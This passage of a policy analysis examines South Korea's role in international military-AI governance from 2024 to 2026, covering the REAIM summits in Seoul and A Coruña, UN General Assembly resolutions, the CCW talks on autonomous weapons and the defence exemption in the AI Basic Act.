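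In Point 5, on nuclear weapons, endorsers stress that it is "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". A nuclear-armed state that followed this would keep people in control of the launch order, the warning data that reaches its leader beforehand, and the steps that carry out the order. But each state decides which actions are critical, so software that filters radar signals before an officer sees them might or might not be covered. The point does not exclude AI from nuclear command, despite headlines such as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Endorsers also stress the need to keep AI from helping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but do not say how.

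Point 9 comes closest to a rule for armed robots. Under it, humans remain responsible and accountable for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to a machine. In practice, a state should be able to name a person who answers for an attack, but that person could be the operator, the commander or the developer. States should also maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. "Appropriate" might mean that a person approves each shot, or only that a commander chooses the area and switches the weapon on. On the looser reading, a state could endorse the Blueprint and keep its Harpy drones, and the MND could still pursue "full automation" in its third stage.

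In point 10 of the Blueprint, endorsers commit to "further discussions" on measures such as rigorous testing, national oversight, continuous monitoring and training. A state could meet this commitment without testing anything. In point 11, they encourage effective legal review procedures and exchanges of good practice. Parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already have a firmer duty under Article 36 to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The Blueprint does not solve three problems with these reviews that RSIS notes: few countries are able to do them, the protocol does not define how to do them, and general-purpose software is harder to assess than a missile.

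Point 12 requires nothing new of states. In it, endorsers stress that work on responsible AI can proceed alongside research, development and experimentation and does "not hamper" them. That suited South Korea, which had crewed-uncrewed programmes under way in all three services. The point is less clear about what should happen when a safeguard does slow development. For example, a ministry that wanted a drone quickly could cite point 12 to argue against holding it back until it passes its tests.

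In point 17, endorsers acknowledge that they need to discuss rules for collecting, storing, processing, exchanging and deleting data. No minimum standard applies in the meantime, and states do not have to show their datasets to anyone. RSIS sees no incentive for armed forces to do so voluntarily.

South Korea had backed three texts on military AI in nineteen months, and the newest was in some respects the weakest.

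| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Political Declaration (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Humans stay responsible; oversight takes account of their limited time and capacity | Training against over-trust in machines; senior oversight of high-consequence systems | Humans stay responsible; "appropriate" involvement |
| Testing | Warning against adoption without enough testing | Appropriate and rigorous testing throughout a system's life | Further discussion |
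| Legal review | No specific provision | Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews | Encouragement to develop procedures |
| Data | Handling consistent with law; protection and quality controls from early design | Data sources that a state's own defence staff can audit | Further discussion |
| Nuclear weapons | No provision | No provision | Human control and involvement |

By endorsing the American Declaration, South Korea had already accepted that it should test military AI rigorously. Ten months later, it hosted a summit where states agreed only to discuss testing. The softer wording may have been intended to widen support, but the Blueprint started with only 61 endorsers, compared with the Declaration's 54 six months earlier.

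### A system that recommends targets

In another version of the truck example, software combines drone video with other intelligence and recommends the truck behind the ridge as a target, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. The Blueprint applies to this software even though it does not fire the weapon, because point 4 lists decision-support systems for combat among the uses that deserve particular attention.

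Under point 9, the commander is still responsible if the truck turns out to be a farmer's. Human involvement also looks sufficient, since a person approves every strike. But if the software proposes forty targets an hour, the commander has only ninety seconds for each. The Blueprint sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require anyone to check the recommendation against another source. The likely failure is automation bias, in which people over-trust a machine and approve whatever it recommends. Under the Political Declaration, states should train users to guard against this. The Blueprint's nearest equivalent is that personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" the output, but trust is a doubtful goal if the commander has no time to understand, explain or trace it.

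The army could introduce the software while its government was still discussing test standards. Its lawyers could argue over whether a program that only makes recommendations counts as a means or method of warfare and so needs a review. South Korea's worst problem might be data, because its forces have so little on enemy drones. Software trained without enough of that data could be least reliable at finding the drones it is meant to find, and point 17 would only oblige the government to discuss the problem.

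A careful army and a careless one could therefore both use this system and claim to follow the Blueprint. Critics could best challenge the careless army by asking its commander why the software picked that truck. If the commander could not answer, the army would have fallen short of point 9.

### Who endorsed it and who did not

The foreign ministry counted 61 states supporting the Blueprint when the summit closed. RSIS wrote of "more than 60" in January 2025, which doesn't show whether more joined later. The public list of supporters is incomplete. Daum reported that the ministry's examples were South Korea, Japan, Pakistan, the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Switzerland and Ukraine. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) adds Germany, Asia Financial's *China Won't Sign Global Pact on Responsible Use of AI in Military* adds the Netherlands and Singapore, and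 *International Guidelines for Military AI* adds Australia. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) adds Canada, and RSIS adds Brunei and the Philippines, for a total of sixteen named states.

According to Lee, about 30 states sent government representatives but did not endorse the Blueprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation names China, India and Israel among them, but gives no reason for India or Israel. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed it by January 2025. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had not, although all four had attended the Singapore consultation.

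The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, so The Japan Times (2024) was wrong to count it among the participants that refused to endorse the Blueprint. As a result, nobody at the summit asked one of the world's two largest nuclear powers to accept the Blueprint's nuclear wording.

### China and the nuclear wording

China gave no public reason for its decision. The day after the summit, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the Chinese delegation had presented its own principles, including prudence, a people-centred approach and multilateralism, and that other parties had received them well. She also cited the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which President Xi Jinping had proposed in October 2023. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) does not mention the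 Blueprint. Global Times (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping the matter.

Outside analysts have offered explanations for China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* states that China objected mainly to the language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. This is consistent with China's endorsement of the earlier Call to Action, which did not mention nuclear weapons. But the Blueprint also added points on legal review and control over the use of force, so the sequence of events doesn't establish that China objected to the nuclear language in point 5. The Asia Pacific Foundation suggests that China wanted to avoid constraints in its military competition with the United States, and that it prefers frameworks led by the United Nations to ones it sees as Western.

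In Lima on 16 November 2024, ten weeks after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) describe the agreement in matching terms. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

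China evidently had no objection in principle to human control over nuclear use. The Lima sentence is much narrower than point 5, though, because it covers only the decision itself and not the actions that inform it and carry it out. A government that wanted AI in its early-warning system could accept the Lima sentence and refuse point 5. The broader nuclear wording could therefore still explain China's refusal, but Lima is just as compatible with the explanation about forums. China may have been willing to make a statement jointly with Washington that it would not sign at a summit run by American partners. Without an explanation from Beijing, the nuclear wording is only a plausible obstacle.

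### The problem of enforcement

The Blueprint has no penalties for states that ignore it, no monitoring body and no budget. Experts told The Japan Times that endorsers might not keep to it, given the military advantages of AI. RSIS was more concerned about the lack of guidance and money, which would leave even a willing government unsure how to begin. RSIS proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and more funding for the Global Commission to help.

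Cho (2024), in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, called the Blueprint "just the beginning" and promised to turn its principles into concrete actions. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the whole world would never join and that how to deal with countries that do not comply was "a complicated dilemma". Giacomo Persi Paoli, an official at the UN's disarmament research institute, defended the slow pace, saying many countries would stay away if the process moved too fast.

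China backed the vague text and declined the more specific one, which gives that defence some support. But patience also had a drawback, because armies were already using AI in Ukraine and Gaza while diplomats discussed how to test it. Working groups alone would not have solved the problem either. The Political Declaration had them, and its process stopped in 2025 after the change of government in Washington, according to Just Security. South Korea and the Netherlands took the subject to the UN General Assembly within weeks of the Seoul summit, and left the details of implementation to the next summit, in A Coruña.

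## UN resolutions, the third summit and rules at home, 2024 to 2026

By 16 October 2024, five weeks after the Seoul summit, South Korea and the Netherlands had submitted a draft resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly. Its 22 original sponsors included the United States and all the Seoul co-hosts, according to the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). Like the Blueprint, Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but every UN member can vote on them, including Russia, which the organisers had left out of the Seoul summit.

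### Three resolutions on military AI

Such drafts go first to the First Committee, where all members debate disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The Assembly adopted this one as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. It was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Governments then sent in their views, and the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarised them that June.

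The second resolution, 80/58, added three days of informal talks in Geneva. When the sponsors introduced it in November 2025, the Dutch delegate promised a gradual approach with no fixed endpoint, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The South Korean delegate said that his country had also convened a Security Council debate on AI that September, and that about 80 states and observers took part.

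On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The United States had sponsored the first resolution but opposed the second. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the US delegation said the text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. This objection overstated what three days of informal talks could do. The change of government in Washington explains the reversal better than the modest additions to the text do.

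According to UN Transcripts, Russia's delegate objected that "responsible use" was a Western concept with criteria not found in humanitarian law, and that the draft promoted closed formats such as REAIM. Iran also disliked the word "responsible", and said a few countries must not monopolise new technology. In The Hague, Park Jin had predicted this kind of resistance from latecomers.

China is not listed among the states that opposed 80/58 or abstained, so it either voted for the resolution or did not vote. This fits the Asia Pacific Foundation's view that China prefers to discuss military AI at the UN. It does not show that China would accept the Blueprint's terms at the UN, because the terms of 80/58 were much less demanding.

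The Geneva talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that experts described AI already used in combat, such as the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave commanders less time for judgement. They proposed remedies ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected anything binding, and the participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the months before the autumn session to work out possible next steps.

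South Korea and the Netherlands then sponsored a third resolution, which the First Committee adopted on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). A year earlier, the second resolution had received 166 votes there by Klare's count, or 163 according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Support grew slightly even after the United States had turned against the resolutions. But the dialogue does not commit any country to a result, and it will be less useful if the countries with the most advanced military AI do not take part.

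### The A Coruña summit

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The organisers had planned it for the second half of 2025, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) suggests that governments lost some momentum during the delay. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran another round of regional consultations in 2025, and Kenya again hosted the African one (UNIDIR, 2026).

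By the close of the summit, 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, and Spain's undated list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. That list includes South Korea and the other Seoul co-hosts but not the United States or China, which makes this the first REAIM document that neither of those two countries has endorsed.

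Even 45 is well below the Blueprint's 61 supporters. Of the sixteen governments publicly named as Blueprint supporters, only the United States and Brunei are missing from Spain's list, so most of the lost support came from countries that press reports from Seoul did not name. South Korea kept its main partners but lost much of the wider group that the regional consultations were meant to win over.

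Delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Both explanations are plausible, but relations worsened and the text became more demanding at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated using the numbers. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not.

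No host for a fourth summit had emerged by late February. Pathways to Action addresses "upcoming REAIM hosts" without naming one, and RSIS saw no sign of a summit in 2027. RSIS recommended that any future meeting work on implementing existing documents instead of producing more. UNIDIR's director wanted REAIM to fit in better with the growing UN processes. South Korea is sponsoring both REAIM and the UN processes, so it has an interest in how they fit together.

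### What Pathways to Action adds and leaves out

Pathways to Action (REAIM) has 28 points. The first six are background, and point 7 invites states, companies, universities and others "as applicable" to take the steps in the remaining 21. These steps are often firmer than the Blueprint's, but all of them are only invited.

| Subject | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|
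| Human role | "Appropriate" involvement | Software supports human judgement and does not replace it; involvement depends on function, training and fatigue, among other things |
| Testing | Further discussion | Robust testing, written into purchasing rules, for defined uses |
| Legal review | Encouragement to develop procedures | Reviews of AI-enabled weapons, consistent with existing obligations |
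| Data | Further discussion | Protection against leaks, poisoning and manipulation |
| Records | Personnel able to trace outputs | Audit trails, incident reports and lessons learned |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement | No provision |

The new steps in Pathways to Action would affect how an army uses the targeting software that recommends a truck behind a ridge as a target. Under point 13, the commander would train on the software before using it in operations. Under point 15, the army would limit it to uses that testers had validated, so software that had passed tests on military convoys in open country would need new tests before anyone used it in a town. If the truck turned out to be a farmer's, the audit trail in point 18 would help investigators reconstruct what the software recommended and what the commander saw.

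They would not give the commander more time for each target, because Pathways to Action also sets no minimum time. It does list fatigue among the factors that should determine how much human involvement is appropriate, which is relevant to soldiers who watch border cameras.

Point 21 suggests a national focal point, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate between departments. That would suit South Korea, where the foreign ministry negotiates the principles and the MND would have to apply them. Other points cover measures between states, such as facility visits, joint exercises and crisis communications, but these are mostly voluntary or apply only where national security permits.

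The nuclear commitment has disappeared. In September 2025, the Global Commission, the expert group that the Dutch government announced in The Hague, had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. But the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had all accepted nuclear wording in Seoul, so a dislike of conditions cannot fully explain the omission.

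In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution, 80/23, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) attributes to Britain and France a policy in almost the same words as point 5 of the Blueprint, yet both voted against the resolution. They were evidently willing to describe their own policy, but not to have the Assembly demand one. South Korea was not among the nine opponents, so it may have supported the resolution or abstained.

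Removing the nuclear wording did not bring China back. This weakens the theory that the wording was China's main reason for refusing the Blueprint, but does not refute it, because China may have had other reasons not to sign this time. It may have disliked the new practical steps or seen little reason to sign after the United States stayed out.

Pathways to Action omits two more of the Commission's five core recommendations, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS attributed this to the cost of new forums. Eight months later, South Korea and the Netherlands got part of the permanent dialogue idea through the First Committee as the "structured dialogue".

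### South Korea and the autonomous weapons talks

The military AI resolutions cover everything from logistics to targeting. A separate group, the CCW expert group in Geneva, deals with weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It had until 2026 to draft the elements of a possible instrument, and it works by consensus, so any country can block a text. Since 2023, a group of states led by Austria has also taken the subject to the General Assembly every year.

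South Korea has supported this track more than it has led it. On 12 May 2025, Australia delivered a statement on behalf of itself, South Korea and 19 other countries that welcomed the expert group's progress (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025). It is hard to tell from the statement whether its signatories wanted a treaty soon. That September, 42 states declared the draft elements ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. France and Germany signed that declaration but Britain did not, although all three had joined the May statement.

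The clearest evidence of how South Korea voted is from December 2025, when the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on the treaty's members to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United Nations lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, and the abstainers as Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. South Korea is in neither group, so it almost certainly voted in favour, unless it missed the vote. It was not among the 21 original sponsors listed in the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

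South Korea also did not explain its position under its own name, though it did explain its position on the landmine treaty in the same session. Reaching Critical Will lists explanations from ten delegations, including one that Britain gave for a group of states that may or may not have included South Korea. Support for the annual resolution was about the same in 2026, judging by the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

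The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A June draft had required states to be able to adequately predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's behaviour. It had also limited how many attacks a weapon could make by itself and barred changes to its targets or mission without human approval. The final report omitted all of these provisions, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an account of the session in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21.

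Some of the arguments over the draft were technical. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainability" were unclear, and a team from the University of Nottingham responded with definitions. It defined traceability, for instance, as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that someone could reconstruct them. Türkiye objected that nobody could demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan agreed, but said a weapon still had to be predictable. Italy argued that tracing and explaining a system's behaviour helps the people responsible for it find biases and prevent unintended attacks.

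*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that blamed the United States and Russia for the main cuts. The newspaper's anonymous sources said each country had brought roughly ten legal experts to a closed meeting and rewritten the text over the last 15 hours, faster than smaller delegations could follow. The two countries also removed a requirement for human review before an attack on a target chosen by AI.

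The expert group's text, the one most likely to become law, lost safeguards similar to those South Korea had endorsed in Seoul and A Coruña. The deleted limits on independent attacks would also have mattered for South Korea's loitering munitions, including the Harpy. Six weeks after the session, on 14 October, the army announced an exercise at Yangpyeong that combined AI, robots and uncrewed vehicles with regular troops, as Hankyoreh 21 noted.

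### The 2026 review conference

CCW members decided what to do with the report at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, and delegates met in informal session all week. After overnight talks, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

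That formula used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", which would have pointed towards a treaty. It left out the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. An "instrument" can be a binding protocol or another political declaration, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that the agreement left its legal force open. The consensus rule also gives Russia and the United States the same veto over the result that they had over the mandate.

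Deen and CNA both identify the United States and Russia as leading opponents of firmer terms, and neither lists South Korea among them. South Korea's conduct up to 2025 suggests it could accept the outcome, although it did not announce that position at the conference. It has backed the Geneva talks, signed up to voluntary rules and let others lead the campaign for a treaty.

Rauf expects the countries that most want binding rules to consider leaving the CCW if talks there fail over the next two years. They would be following the example of the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention. South Korea never joined that ban, so a treaty made the same way might well not bind its forces.

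### The AI Basic Act and the ministry's own rules

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, came into force in January 2026. It requires developers and operators of "high-impact" systems, such as those that screen loan applicants, to manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. Article 4 exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, such as a system an army uses to choose targets, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. The European Union's AI Act also exempts military systems.

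The exemption covers only purely military systems, so a company that sells a language model to both hospitals and the army should still have duties under the Act towards its civilian customers. A version built for the army alone would probably fall outside the Act. As the MND buys more from civilian firms such as Naver Cloud, the Act could apply to a product's civilian version but not to a military version built on the same software.

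Rules for purely military AI therefore have to come from the MND, defence legislation or international law. Kim Yong-hyun promised in Seoul that the ministry would work to keep military AI within ethical standards. Outsiders can check that promise only against published rules, and they can draw some questions from the Blueprint's implementing points.

To apply point 9, on human responsibility and involvement, ethics guidance from the MND would have to specify who approves an attack at each stage of automation. The ministry's three-stage plan does not specify this for full automation. The guidance would also have to cover software that only recommends targets.

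The Political Declaration is the better standard for testing, because almost any guidance would satisfy point 10 of the Blueprint. To meet the Declaration's standard, the army would have to measure more than the firepower and survivability it planned to study in its pilot regiment. Most importantly, it would have to measure how often the software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one.

South Korea's firmest duty is the legal review in point 11. It has been a party to Additional Protocol I since 1982, so Article 36 already requires it to review new weapons, whatever the MND's ethics guidance contains. A weapon whose software changes after the review is a harder case. One of the clauses the expert group deleted in September would have required a new review when developers changed how an existing autonomous weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets.

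The ministry could settle some of this in the procurement law it was still seeking in November 2026. Pathways to Action asks states to write testing requirements into their purchasing rules, and the ministry wants a separate law mainly to buy drones and AI faster. A bill that shortened the paperwork but kept a mandatory test of target recognition could serve both aims. If the bill also cut the tests, South Korea would move away from the text it endorsed in A Coruña.
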